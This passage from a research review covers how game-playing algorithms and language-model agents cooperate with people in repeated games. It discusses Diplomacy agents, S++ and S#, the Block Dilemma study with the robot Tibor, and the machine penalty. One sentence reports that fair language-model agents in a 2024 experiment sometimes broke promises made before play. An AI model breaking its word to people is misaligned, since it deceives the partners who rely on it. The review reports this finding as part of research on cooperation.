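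For the full game, the researchers tested DORA against SearchBot, an agent that improves on a model of human play by searching for an equilibrium on each turn. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), which introduced SearchBot, reports that it ranked in the top 2% of human players on a popular Diplomacy website. Each test game had one copy of one agent and six copies of another. Players share the score in proportion to the squares of their supply-centre counts, so seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

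| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |

Neither agent scored above an equal share (14.3%) when it played with six copies of the other, as a stronger agent should have. This suggests that each depends on partners who play its own way. The last two rows are stronger evidence, because those agents differ only in the random numbers used in training. Self-play apparently led them to different conventions.

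Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent that started from human games and always considered orders people were likely to give. It scored 36.3% against six SearchBots but only 3.2% against six DORAs. The starting point therefore affects which convention the agent learns, and some conventions work much better than others with human-like partners.

### Learning that stays close to human play

These results led to a method that rewards an agent for its payoff but penalises it for straying from human behaviour. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a model τ to imitate the moves in a collection of human games. Their agent, Diplodocus, then chooses its strategy π to maximise

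u(π) − λD(π‖τ),

where u is the expected payoff and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ is very large, the agent just imitates people. If λ is 0, it maximises its own payoff.

Once the calculation has settled, the probability of each move a is proportional to

τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ),

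where Q(a) is the move's average payoff. Suppose two moves pay equally well and people make one of them nine times as often as the other. The agent will then favour it by nine to one as well. The rarer move becomes equally likely only if it pays about 2.2λ more. Even a small penalty can therefore settle a choice between equally good conventions in favour of the one people use, while leaving the agent free to make an unusual move that pays much better.

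People also differ in how well they play, so the algorithm draws a random λ for each player when it predicts their moves. Some of the simulated players therefore imitate people closely, while others mostly pursue their payoff. Diplodocus then chooses its own move with a low λ, which is meant to make it play better than the human-like partners it predicts.

The researchers tested four agents in 50 games each, with a total of 62 people ranging from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which one.

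| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play kept close to human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker penalty | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best reply to the imitation model | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

DORA did about as well as an average player despite its unfamiliar conventions. But it scored only half as much as either version of Diplodocus, a gap much larger than the standard errors of 3 to 4 points. Diplodocus scored higher than BRBot with people too, but the errors are too large to show that it is better. In a larger test against other programs, Diplodocus scored 28% to 29% and BRBot scored 18%. BRBot may be weaker because it prepares for blunders that the imitation model makes more often than real people do.

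Part of the gap between Diplodocus and DORA could reflect general skill, because human games also teach an agent which moves are good. But DORA learned to play the two-player version very well without human data, so general skill is less likely to explain the whole gap.

Starting from human play is not enough. In the test against other programs, an agent that began by imitating people and then trained through ordinary self-play scored 15%, and its moves became less human-like during training. A version that kept human-like suggestions for its moves throughout training scored 20%. Bakhtin and colleagues also asked three expert players to judge the agents' moves without knowing which agent had made them. When asked which agent they would most like to cooperate with, each expert chose one of the Diplodocus agents.

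Human data helps most where people share a convention. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, some people reciprocate and others always defect, so an agent that stays close to human play still has to find out which kind of partner it has.

More recent work uses language models, which have already learned from human writing. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes one to play Diplomacy. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) addresses repeated games more directly. Its experiment describes a particular cooperative equilibrium in the prompt to test whether AI agents can follow it. This description reduces the agents' uncertainty about each other's strategies. Outside an experiment, someone would have to brief both players, and a person who meets such an agent will not have read its prompt.

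## Learning too slowly for a human partner

A learner that would eventually settle on a good equilibrium has to reach it while its partner is still playing. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues estimate that experimenters can ask people to play at most about 100 rounds, and note that many algorithms need thousands even in the simplest games. The Q-learning sellers that Calvano and colleagues simulated took 850,000 rounds to settle.

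A short calculation shows why Q-learning takes so long. Suppose a Q-learner in the running example has γ = 0.9, a learning rate of 0.1 and starting values of 0, and that both players happen to cooperate in every round from the start. Endless mutual cooperation is worth 20 in total. When the learner updates its estimate Q of that value, the new estimate is

0.9Q + 0.1(2 + 0.9Q) = 0.99Q + 0.2,

so each round closes only 1% of the gap between the estimate and 20. After 50 rounds the estimate is 7.9, and it takes 230 rounds to reach 18.

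The learner only has to rank its two moves correctly, which can happen well before its estimates are accurate. But real play is less favourable than this example, because a learner that remembers the last joint move has eight entries in its table and so updates each one only about six times on average in 50 rounds. A higher learning rate would speed up learning, but each chance event would overwrite more of the learner's earlier estimates.

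### Learning curves in self-play

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compared the speed of eight algorithms by pairing each with a copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, with 50 trials per algorithm. Mutual cooperation paid 0.60 and mutual defection 0.20. A player who defected on a cooperator got 1 and the cooperator got 0, so two players choosing at random would average 0.45.

| Algorithm | How it learns | Average payoff in self-play |
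|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | Minimises regret using only its own payoffs | 0.40–0.45 well past round 100 |
| Satisficing | Keeps a move while it pays well enough | 0.40–0.45 well past round 100 |
| Sarsa | Estimates long-run values, much like Q-learning | 0.40–0.45 well past round 100 |
| WoLF-PHC | Adjusts slowly when winning and fast when losing | 0.40–0.45 well past round 100 |
| M-Qubed | Balances best replies against caution and optimism | 0.40–0.45 well past round 100 |
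| Fictitious play | Replies to the partner's past frequencies | Falls to 0.20 within 100 rounds |
| Model-based learner | Replies to a model of the partner's reactions | Falls to 0.20 within 100 rounds |
| S++ | Switches among ready-made strategies | Rises to 0.60 within 100 rounds |

The first five typically learn to cooperate or defect eventually, but someone who played one of them for 50 rounds would see it choose between the two almost at random, with roughly equal odds. Cooperating with such a partner doesn't make it more likely to cooperate in return, so a person who noticed this would have good reason to defect. The algorithm would then be learning from a partner who defects.

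Fictitious play and the model-based learner are fast enough for a human partner, but what they learn quickly is to defect.

### Twenty-five algorithms at three game lengths

An algorithm that learns slowly in the prisoner's dilemma might do better in other games. Crandall and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, in which 25 algorithms played one another in games with two players and two moves each. Each player can rank the four outcomes of such a game in 24 ways, which gives 576 combinations, or 144 different structures if games that differ only in how the moves are labelled count as one.

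The games lasted 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds, and Crandall and colleagues ranked the algorithms on six measures:

- average payoff over all games and partners
- the share of partners against whom the algorithm earned more than any other
- its worst relative score against any partner
- its share of the population in a simulation of evolution over 10,000 generations
- its results in two kinds of elimination tournament

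The table gives the range of each algorithm's ranks over the six measures, with 1 the best and 25 the worst.

| Algorithm | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 50,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1–2 | 1 | 1–2 |
| Fictitious play | 1–4 | 6–12 | 10–16 |
| Model-based learner | 5–11 | 4–11 | 7–14 |
| GIGA-WoLF | 13–17 | 15–19 | 21–23 |
| M-Qubed | 14–17 | 19–21 | 3–5 |
| WoLF-PHC | 15–18 | 11–14 | 11–18 |
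| Exp3 | 15–19 | 23–25 | 6–15 |
| Q-learning | 17–19 | 17–20 | 4–7 |

Q-learning and M-Qubed rank far higher in the longest games than in the shortest, so slow learning explains much of their poor performance at 100 rounds. GIGA-WoLF, a gradient method designed to eliminate external regret, falls further behind as the games get longer, so its results must have another explanation. WoLF-PHC ranks no higher than 11th on any measure.

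The high rank of fictitious play in short games is more surprising, since it can never cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. But the prisoner's dilemma is only one of the 144 game structures, and in many of the others, responding well to the partner's habits probably brings a high payoff immediately. Over 100 rounds, a short-sighted algorithm that learns quickly can earn more than a far-sighted one that is still experimenting.

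S++ came first partly because it has less to learn. Before the first move, it uses both players' payoffs to work out a set of complete strategies, so during play it only has to find one that suits its partner. How it chooses among them also matters. Crandall and colleagues gave the same set to more conventional selection methods, including Exp3 and one that sometimes picks at random, and these did well in far fewer combinations of game and partner. They credit S++ with reaching cooperation quickly and rarely abandoning it afterwards.

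All the partners in this comparison were algorithms, and even the shortest games were twice as long as those people usually play in experiments.

### How the fast learners did with people

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tested the two more promising fast learners, S++ and the model-based learner, with 58 people from a university campus, almost all of them graduate students or postdocs. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken, Shapley's game and Chaos. The researchers designed Chaos, which has three moves per player, so that no move would look obviously right. Participants could see both players' payoffs, but did not know whether they were playing with a person or a program. They earned between $5 and $15 depending on how well they did.

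| Partner | Who earned most over the first 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| A person | S++ and people earned about the same overall, and the model-based learner earned less |
| S++ | S++ earned most in each of the four games, and people earned more overall than the model-based learner |
| Model-based learner | S++ tended to earn more than people, and both earned more than the model-based learner, with some variation between games |

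When two copies of S++ played each other, their payoffs rose during every game as they learned to coordinate. They did better than pairs of people in every game except Chicken, where they lost too much early on by trying to make each other yield. S++ did as well with people as people did with each other, but this was not a high standard, because pairs of people did not consistently improve and often failed to find a compromise that would have benefited both.

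Crandall and colleagues later described a user study with the same three kinds of player, number of games and game length. Several researchers worked on both papers, so this is almost certainly the same experiment and adds no independent confirmation. The later paper does add a measure of cooperation, the share of rounds in which a pair played the Nash bargaining solution. S++ and a person did so in under 30% of rounds over the four games. Two players choosing at random would do so in 25% of rounds in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. S++ cooperated with people about as often as people cooperated with each other.

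Copies of S++ learned to cooperate with each other in games of the same length, so the algorithm was fast enough. It still did not get people to cooperate consistently, so slow learning is not the only obstacle.

### The cost of exploration

In a short game, the exploration an algorithm needs to learn can also damage cooperation. Suppose a learner in the running example has learned to cooperate but still explores in 10% of rounds by choosing one of its two moves at random. On average, half of those choices are defections, so it defects without provocation in 5% of rounds, or 2.5 times in 50 rounds.

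When the learner slips against a tit-for-tat partner, it gains 1 immediately but loses 2 when the partner retaliates in the next round. The net loss of 1 per slip is small for the learner.

With a grim-trigger partner, the first slip ends cooperation for good. The chance of at least one slip in 50 rounds is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%,

and it is more likely than not to happen by round 14. On average the partner cooperates in only about 18 of the 50 rounds. What the learner earns after the slip depends on how quickly it notices.

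| Partner, and what the learner does after a slip | Total without exploration | Average total with 10% exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, learner keeps cooperating | 100 | 98 |
| Grim trigger, learner switches to defection at once | 100 | 68 |
| Grim trigger, learner keeps trying to cooperate | 100 | 39 |

Exploring less would protect cooperation better but make it harder to discover. At an exploration rate of 2%, the chance of setting off grim trigger falls to 39%, but a learner that currently defects would try cooperating only once in 100 rounds. To experience mutual cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner, such a learner must cooperate twice in a row. Even at an exploration rate of 10%, it has only about an 11% chance of doing so in 50 rounds if it keeps preferring defection.

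How much this matters with people depends on how forgiving they are. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI. Among the 54 who could not exchange messages with the model, an estimated 40% used grim trigger and 9% used tit-for-tat. In the session that Dal Bó and Fréchette reported with the running example's payoffs, people played with each other, and an estimated 21% used grim trigger and 40% used tit-for-tat.

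The 40% estimate may overstate how harshly people would punish a slip. GPT-5.2 hardly ever defected first, so the experiment contains few examples of people responding to an unprovoked defection. When people did face a defection, they punished it in 32% to 72% of cases, depending on the condition, and for only 0.5 to 1.5 rounds on average. The payoff lost through a slip with a human partner therefore probably lies between the losses against tit-for-tat and grim trigger.

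In another of Crandall and colleagues' user studies, many participants defected after several rounds of mutual cooperation, which almost always lowered their payoffs.

### Learning before the game starts

These limits apply to an algorithm that learns how to play while playing with its partner. An algorithm that trains beforehand can use as many rounds as it needs, and then only has to identify what kind of partner it has.

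An algorithm can learn very quickly whether its partner is likely to reciprocate. Suppose 40% of people always defect and the rest reciprocate, and that everyone departs from their strategy in one round in six. These figures are close to what Anwar and Georgalos estimated for people who could not send messages. An algorithm given these figures starts with a 60% belief that its partner reciprocates. If the partner cooperates in the first round, the belief rises to 88%, and if the partner defects, it falls to 23%. Two rounds of mutual cooperation raise it to 97%. But no amount of mutual cooperation would reveal whether the partner is using tit-for-tat or grim trigger, so the algorithm still could not predict how much an accidental defection would reduce its payoff.

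Neural networks can learn to make such inferences without being given the figures. Those that Weis and colleagues trained with varied partners did so, although the partners were all programs. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration (2025)* reports a test with 119 people, who each played three four-minute rounds with different agents. An agent that inferred its partner's strategy achieved higher team scores than two strong alternatives, which shows that four minutes can be long enough to adapt to a stranger. However, the players shared a single team score, so they had no conflict of interest. The prisoner's dilemma is difficult because each player can gain by exploiting the other.

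Long training can also lead an algorithm to play differently from people. Anwar and Georgalos cite an experiment by Kasberger and co-authors that compared Q-learners with people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The algorithms cooperated less than people when cooperation was risky, and partly relied on a strategy that people hardly ever use.

Language models start a game with knowledge of human behaviour, but the evidence on how well they learn during play is mixed. Singh found that they adapted more slowly than people when an opponent changed strategy partway through a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) found that groups of people reliably improved over ten coordination games, while groups of language models typically showed no improvement and sometimes got worse. Both studies predate the strongest current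 models.

A player can predict its partner well and still fail to use the prediction to improve the outcome for both, so the difficulty is probably not just an inability to predict. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) fitted computer programs to the choices that people and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, made in repeated interactions. The program that described Gemini used a more sophisticated model of the opponent than the one that described people.

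The experiment by Anwar and Georgalos gives the most direct evidence of how people and a current kind of AI agent play a game with conflicting interests. Each participant played seven games, averaging five rounds each, with a new copy of GPT-5.2 that had no memory of earlier games. Without any messages, the model cooperated in the first round of 98% to 100% of games, so it did not have to learn to cooperate by trial and error, as a Q-learner would.

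Even so, both players cooperated in only 45% of rounds. Cooperation broke down in 64% of the games, and the person defected first in nearly all of these. Joint cooperation rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. Since the model started afresh each time, this improvement must have come from the participants, who needed several games to learn how their partner played.

GPT-5.2 was also slow to resume cooperating after cooperation broke down. Without messages, it almost always punished a defection. The punishment lasted 2.4 rounds on average, and in about 60% of cases it continued until the game ended. In such short games, a person who defected once to test the model often had no chance to restore cooperation.

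## Efficient outcomes that people find risky or unfair

S++ learns to cooperate with copies of itself within 50 rounds, but with people it played the Nash bargaining solution in fewer than 30% of rounds. To find out why, Whiting and colleagues studied a game that offers several kinds of cooperation. The algorithm kept trying for outcomes with high payoffs, while people who couldn't talk to their partner usually settled for a safer outcome with a lower payoff.

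### How S++ and S# choose a strategy

*Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) introduced S++, an algorithm that chooses among complete strategies it computes from the payoffs. The version that Crandall and colleagues tested with people had 13 strategies to choose from. Ten of them came from five compromises that the two players might agree on. One compromise is roughly equal, two give one player as much as possible while leaving the other at least its maximin value, and two more add variety. Each compromise either repeats one outcome every round or alternates between two.

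The algorithm derives two candidate strategies from each compromise. One plays its part of the compromise. The other, a trigger strategy, also punishes any departure by the partner until the partner has lost what it gained. The remaining candidates include the maximin strategy and a learner that makes the best reply to the partner's past behaviour.

S++ then assigns each candidate a potential, ρ. For a compromise, ρ is the average payoff per round if the partner goes along with it. In the running example, some of the potentials would be as follows.

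| Candidate | What the partner must do | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| Defect in every second round | Always cooperate | 2.5 |
| Always cooperate | Always cooperate | 2 |
| Take turns exploiting each other | Take turns | 1.5 |
| Always defect (the maximin strategy) | Nothing | 1 |

The algorithm also keeps an aspiration level, α, which is the average payoff per round that it currently treats as good enough. In Crandall's original version, α starts at the highest potential of any candidate. The algorithm considers only the candidates whose potential is at least α:

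E(t) = { e : ρₑ(t) ≥ α(t) }.

If its current strategy has been earning at least α, the algorithm keeps it. If the strategy has earned a lower average R over m rounds, the algorithm keeps it with probability (R/α)ᵐ and otherwise picks a candidate from the set at random. When it reviews its choice after every round, it updates the aspiration level by

α ← λα + (1 − λ)R,

where R is now the latest payoff and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the aspiration level changes.

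Suppose α starts at 1 and the algorithm earns nothing while it tries its most ambitious strategies. After n rounds, α has fallen to λⁿ. The algorithm first considers a compromise worth 0.7 after 4 rounds if λ = 0.9, but after 36 rounds if λ = 0.99, the value Crandall used in 2014. Partial success delays the compromise further. If the algorithm earns 0.5 per round, the delay is 9 rounds at λ = 0.9 and 92 at λ = 0.99. If it earns 0.7 or more per round, it never considers the compromise.

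The potential of a compromise does not depend on how likely the partner is to accept it. Suppose the payoff is 0 if the partner refuses. A compromise worth 1 has an expected payoff of 0.1 if the partner has a 10% chance of accepting it. A compromise worth 0.7 that the partner will almost certainly accept has an expected payoff of nearly 0.7. S++ still tries the compromise worth 1 before considering the other.

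This optimism works well with other algorithms. Crandall added the rule to four existing methods for choosing among strategies and tested them against twelve partners in ten games. By round 1,000, the average policy regret of all four was below 0.05, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, and well below that of the original versions. The originals had cycled through many poor strategies early on, which made it hard for a partner to coordinate with them.

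Crandall also found a case where optimism hurt performance. Bully, a program that always plays for the outcome with its own highest payoff, leaves its partner little choice but to give in. Giving in often had a low potential, so for the first 100 rounds one of the methods did worse with the new rule than without it.

S# is S++ with the ability to send and respond to messages. When the partner proposes a plan, S# considers only strategies that fit the plan and have a potential of at least α, its aspiration level. If none qualify, it chooses as S++ would. A partner who proposes a modest compromise therefore has no influence until α has fallen far enough.

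### The Block Dilemma

Whiting and colleagues used the Block Dilemma, in which two players take turns picking from nine blocks of different shapes, colours and values until each has three. The same player picks first in every round. A set is valid if its blocks all have the same colour, all have the same shape, or have nothing in common. A valid set earns the sum of its blocks' values in cents, and an invalid set costs its owner a quarter of that sum.

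The three squares are the most valuable set. Whiting and colleagues sorted the game's outcomes into a few types. These are listed below with payoffs from an earlier version of the game, which Crandall and colleagues scored in points.

| Outcome | What happens | Points per round in the earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient Cooperation | One player gets the squares and the other the triangles, and they swap every round | 25 each on average |
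| Aloof Cooperation | Both players collect sets of middling value | 18 each |
| Bullying | The same player gets the squares in every round | 40 and 10 |
| Fighting | The players spoil each other's sets | Both lose points |

Efficient Cooperation is fair over two rounds, but one player has to accept the worse set first and trust the other to accept it in the next round. The points show how much trust this takes. Suppose two players have been playing the safe outcome, 14 rounds remain, and one lets the other have the squares.

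- If the partner reciprocates and they take turns from then on, the player who made the offer earns 350 points instead of 252, a gain of 98.
- If the partner takes the squares again in the next round, and both then return to the safe outcome, the player loses 16 points.
- If the partner takes the offer as a sign of weakness and gets the squares in all 14 rounds, the player loses 112 points.

If the player risks losing only 16 points, making the offer raises their expected total when the partner is more than 14% likely to reciprocate. That threshold rises to 53% if the player risks being bullied until the end of the game. A player who can't talk to the partner has little basis for judging which risk they face.

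Unfairness can also lead people to reject an outcome that would earn them more. *Cooperation collapse in the harmony game* (2026) argues that people care about their payoffs relative to others', and that this helps to explain why they turn down low offers in bargaining experiments and why "win–win" treaties are fragile. In the Block Dilemma, a bullied player gets 10 points while the partner gets 40. If a fight costs each player 5 points, giving in earns the bullied player 15 points more than fighting. But a person who counts each point they are behind as a loss of more than half a point would rather fight.

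### People with people, and algorithms with algorithms

In the first of four studies, Whiting and colleagues paired 40 people with each other for 15 rounds, without telling them how long the game would last. The participants kept what they earned. Ten pairs could talk freely. The other ten had to stay silent, and blinders on the table let them see the blocks but not each other's faces.

The silent pairs mostly cooperated, and did so more as the game went on, but none reached Efficient Cooperation. They usually settled on Aloof Cooperation. In one pair, for example, the first player took the best set for three rounds, and then both played safe for the remaining twelve. The pairs who could talk cooperated in more rounds (p = 0.007), and many took turns at the squares, often from the first round. They earned an average of $1.08 per person per round, compared with $0.67 for the silent pairs.

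The conversations suggest that risk was only part of the problem. Some people didn't see at first that taking turns at the squares paid best. In one pair, a player proposed taking turns with red and blue sets, the other agreed without checking the sums, and they did this for the whole game. In another pair, both players had worked out the best arrangement, but one kept taking the squares to see whether the partner would put up with it. The partner wondered aloud about retaliating, then spoiled a round for both. The first player gave up the squares in the next round, and they took turns from then on.

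For the second study, Whiting and colleagues simulated S# playing with a copy of itself, using 40 pairs with messages and 40 without. Even without messages, the copies often reached Efficient Cooperation, and they almost never played the safe outcome. They also bullied each other more than people did and took longer to settle down, so they earned less in the early rounds. In one pair without messages, one copy got the squares in the first two rounds, the two fought in the third, and they took turns for the remaining twelve.

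Two copies can get past this early conflict because both respond to it in the same way. Each gets low payoffs while it fails to bully the other, so both aspiration levels fall, and both copies still consider taking turns. The silent human pairs also avoided long conflicts, but by settling for less.

### People with the algorithm

The third study paired 45 people with a robot called Tibor, which used S# to choose its blocks. The person always picked first. Tibor could send two kinds of signal, and Whiting and colleagues switched each kind on or off to make four conditions. With strategy signals, Tibor stated what it planned to do and what it expected of the person. Personal signals included facial expressions and remarks about Tibor's feelings. In every condition, people could speak to Tibor using a fixed list of phrases, and S# took their proposals into account.

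When Tibor sent no signals, it and its partner cooperated in about 25% of rounds, less than half the rate in the other conditions. Only three of the twelve people in this condition reached Efficient Cooperation for at least two rounds in a row.

| | Person's earnings per round | Robot's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Without strategy signals | $0.46 | $0.76 |
| With strategy signals | $0.76 | $1.04 |

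Strategy signals increased overall cooperation (p = 0.009) and Efficient Cooperation (p = 0.003). Personal signals alone also increased overall cooperation (p = 0.007), but the evidence that they increased Efficient Cooperation is weaker (p = 0.061).

People cooperated less with the silent robot than with silent people, possibly because they knew it was a robot, because they could speak to it, or because its strategy differed from a person's. The fourth study therefore repeated the silent condition of the first study with ten new participants, but their human partner secretly chose the blocks that S# selected. Whiting and colleagues call this partner a disguised AI.

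The results were similar to those with the silent robot. Fights were more common than between two ordinary people (p = 0.014), and participants earned only about half as much. Overall cooperation was also lower, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.087). The participants thought they were playing with an ordinary person, so prejudice against machines cannot explain the extra fighting. The algorithm's strategy is the most likely cause.

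### How the conflict arises

A person who collects a safe set is offering a compromise, but S# excludes that compromise while its aspiration level is high. One of its candidate strategies can still produce the safe outcome early on, because S++ opens by default with its best reply to the partner's past behaviour, which can lead to Aloof Cooperation in the first two rounds. The selection rule then drops that strategy because the safe outcome's payoff is too low.

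The punishment rule could make matters worse. Suppose S# is following a trigger strategy under which the person should take the triangles, worth 10 points in the earlier version. If the person gets a safe set worth 18 instead, the algorithm would treat this as a profitable departure from the compromise and start punishing the person. The person doesn't know about the compromise, so the punishment would seem unprovoked.

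The algorithm's bids for the squares are just as hard to interpret, because a partner who first takes the squares may be starting to take turns or may intend to keep them in every round. People were often right to be suspicious, since bullying is one of S#'s candidate strategies. In 12 of the 22 games with strategy signals, Tibor proposed that it should always get the squares, and it did so 32 times in all. People made the equivalent proposal in only four of those games. Across all four conditions, the robot earned $0.90 per round and people earned $0.61.

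Of the 45 participants, 36 proposed or agreed to Efficient Cooperation (taking turns) at some point, but only 12 made it their first proposal. The other proposals were mostly for some form of Aloof Cooperation, which S# would have ignored while its aspiration level was high.

When Tibor sent no signals, eight people raised the idea of Efficient Cooperation, and only three of them achieved it. The other five games went wrong in different ways:

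- One person proposed taking turns and tried to do so, but the robot tried to bully them.
- Two people proposed it, then refused to let the robot have the squares when its turn came.
- One person collected a mixed set in a round when the robot was going to let them have the squares.
- One person proposed it only in the last round.

So people caused some of the failures. In the conditions where Tibor sent signals of some kind, 23 of the 28 people who discussed Efficient Cooperation with it later achieved that outcome.

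### How much the four studies show

The fourth study has only ten participants, whom Whiting and colleagues compared with ten pairs from the first study. All the studies use the same game and test only one algorithm, S#. The researchers say that other games and algorithms may give different results.

The fourth study also replaced a person's whole strategy with S#'s, which differs from human play by bullying more, punishing by a fixed rule and starting with a high aspiration level. The results are therefore good evidence that the strategy matters, but weaker evidence that the aspiration rule is responsible. A more direct test would lower S#'s starting aspiration level and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

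The studies also can't fully separate people's reasons for playing safe. Aloof Cooperation is less risky than taking turns, gives both players similar payoffs in every round, and is probably easier to think of. Failing to think of taking turns is unlikely to be the main reason, because 17 of the 23 people who played without strategy signals from Tibor proposed it at some point. Risk and fairness are harder to tell apart. *Human-Algorithm Interaction in the Centipede Game*, an experiment that researchers in Italy planned to run until April 2026, may help. In the Centipede game, players decide in turn whether to stop and take the larger share or let the total grow, and the experiment includes an "equalized" version as well as the standard one.

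### Is the objective at fault, or the model of people?

Whiting and colleagues expect other algorithms to have many of the same problems as S#, because most machines maximise expected utility and people often don't. They cite prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions in which people weigh risks differently from benefits, and a loss usually matters more than a gain of the same size. In the example with 14 rounds left, suppose the player treats the safe outcome as the starting point and counts losses double. The chance of reciprocation needed to justify offering the squares then rises from 14% to 25% if the player can return to the safe outcome, and from 53% to 70% if the partner would bully the player until the end.

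This explains why people might choose the safe outcome, but their caution gives an algorithm that maximises its expected payoff no reason to refuse it. If the algorithm predicts that its partner will play safe, playing safe may well be its best reply. For example, one of S#'s candidate strategies makes the best reply to the partner's past behaviour, and according to Whiting and colleagues it usually ends up at Aloof Cooperation. S# doesn't choose that strategy because it ranks compromises by their payoff if the partner accepts them, regardless of how likely the partner is to accept. On this view, the fault lies in the algorithm's model of people, and its objective could stay the same.

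In the fourth study, however, the disguised algorithm earned roughly what a human partner did, although people earned about half as much with it as with another person. It got the squares often enough to make up for the fights, so the conflict mainly hurt the people. If the algorithm had predicted its partners' behaviour more accurately, it might have calculated that bullying was worthwhile.

Suppose, with the points from the earlier version, that an algorithm always goes for the squares. It earns 40 points when the person gives way and loses 5 in a fight, so it does better than the safe outcome's 18 points if the person gives way in more than 51% of rounds. A payoff maximiser with a perfect model would play safe with people who give way less often than that, and bully the rest. Accurate predictions would thus stop an algorithm from proposing compromises that people find too risky, but would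 make it fair only to the extent that unfairness lowers its own payoff.

The studies provide much less information about the gradient learners described earlier. Those algorithms have no aspiration level and usually fail by drifting into defection, even when mutual cooperation would earn them more. S# has nearly the opposite problem, because it tries for a better outcome and passes up a modest form of cooperation that its partner would accept.

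### Two remedies and later work

Whiting and colleagues propose two ways to bring machines and people closer together. One is to build a detailed model of human behaviour and have the machine choose its best strategy against that model. With an accurate model, the machine would play safe in a silent Block Dilemma. The Diplomacy experiments used a similar approach, in which learning stays close to human play.

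Whiting and colleagues argue that a machine that conforms to what people already do may miss better outcomes, such as the one that silent copies of S# often found and silent people never did. They also say it's very hard to build a model that is accurate in situations for which nobody has collected data.

Crandall's group has since worked on such models in the Junior High Game, a game about groups with conflicting interests and unequal power. Skaggs, Richards and colleagues used the game to study how agents learn to act collectively. *Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics* (Skaggs and Crandall, 2025) compared several ways of learning a model of human players. The best one described the whole range of human behaviour instead of the average, and assumed that people take account of the communities around them. Small societies of simulated players developed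 much as human groups did, with some notable differences, and participants found it hard to tell the simulated players from people.

This is progress towards the accurate models that the first remedy needs, at least for one game. But a program can resemble people without getting them to cooperate more, and human-like play includes human failures. A later paper, *Revisiting the Evolution of Cooperation in Complex Societies* (Skaggs and Crandall), found that cooperation and aggression can coexist in the same game when players have unequal power, depend on one another and can change their social ties. Neither paper repeats the Block Dilemma with a revised S#.

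The other remedy is for the machine to keep proposing efficient outcomes but make them look less risky and more achievable. Tibor's strategy signals are the best evidence for this approach, since they raised both players' earnings. The machine could also take the first risk by letting the person have the squares in the first round. On the earlier scale, it would then earn 8 points less than with the safe outcome, or 16 less if the person took the squares again. But a silent offer may go unnoticed, as suggested by the game in which someone collected a mixed set while the robot was leaving them the squares.

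A more drastic change is to give the machine a different objective. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (2025) describes a machine that estimates which outcome is best for the person and updates the estimate as they play. In the simplest version of the experiment, 80 people each played ten iterations, and the machine slightly changed how it responded in one of the two trials in each iteration. A machine with this objective gains nothing by bullying the person. However, it may have to give up some of its own payoff, which is a poor solution if it is acting for someone else whose interests conflict with the person's.

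People may respond better to fairness than to generosity. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1,152 people played social dilemmas with agents built on language models and could communicate with them. Each agent had a selfish, cooperative or fair persona. Only the fair agents got people to cooperate about as often as people do with each other, even though these agents, like the human participants, sometimes broke promises they had made before the game.

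## What changes when people know the partner is a machine, or can talk to it

In the test with the disguised AI, the algorithm's strategy probably caused the extra fighting, but people's attitudes can also reduce cooperation. Many experiments find a machine penalty, meaning that people cooperate less with a partner they know is a machine than with a person. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of this literature, calls the penalty a recurrent finding but concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation. The experiments differ in how long people play with the same partner, what that partner does and whether the two can talk.

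### True and false labels

*Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) separated the effect of a partner's strategy from the effect of what people were told about the partner. The researchers recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, either with another person or with S++, which cannot send messages. They told about half of the participants truthfully whether their partner was a person or a machine, and misled the rest. Each of the four combinations of actual partner and stated partner had between 160 and 188 people.

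Participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with S++ and in 41% with people. The gap grew during the game because cooperation between people declined while S++ kept its partners' cooperation steady. But people who believed they were playing with a program cooperated less throughout the 50 rounds, whether or not they were right. Disclosing that S++ was a program lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points, enough to cancel its advantage over a human partner.

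In the first round, the label made no significant difference. In the second and third rounds, people were less likely to cooperate with a supposed program than with a supposed person who had made the same moves. Fifty rounds of experience did not remove this bias. Another 190 people saw a message saying that people do better when they treat the bot as a human, but this did not remove the bias either.

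People defected more often against S++ when they were told it was a machine. This lowered its aspiration level further and made it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. Part of the 10-point loss may therefore come from the algorithm's response to the extra defections.

### Why people defect on a cooperative machine

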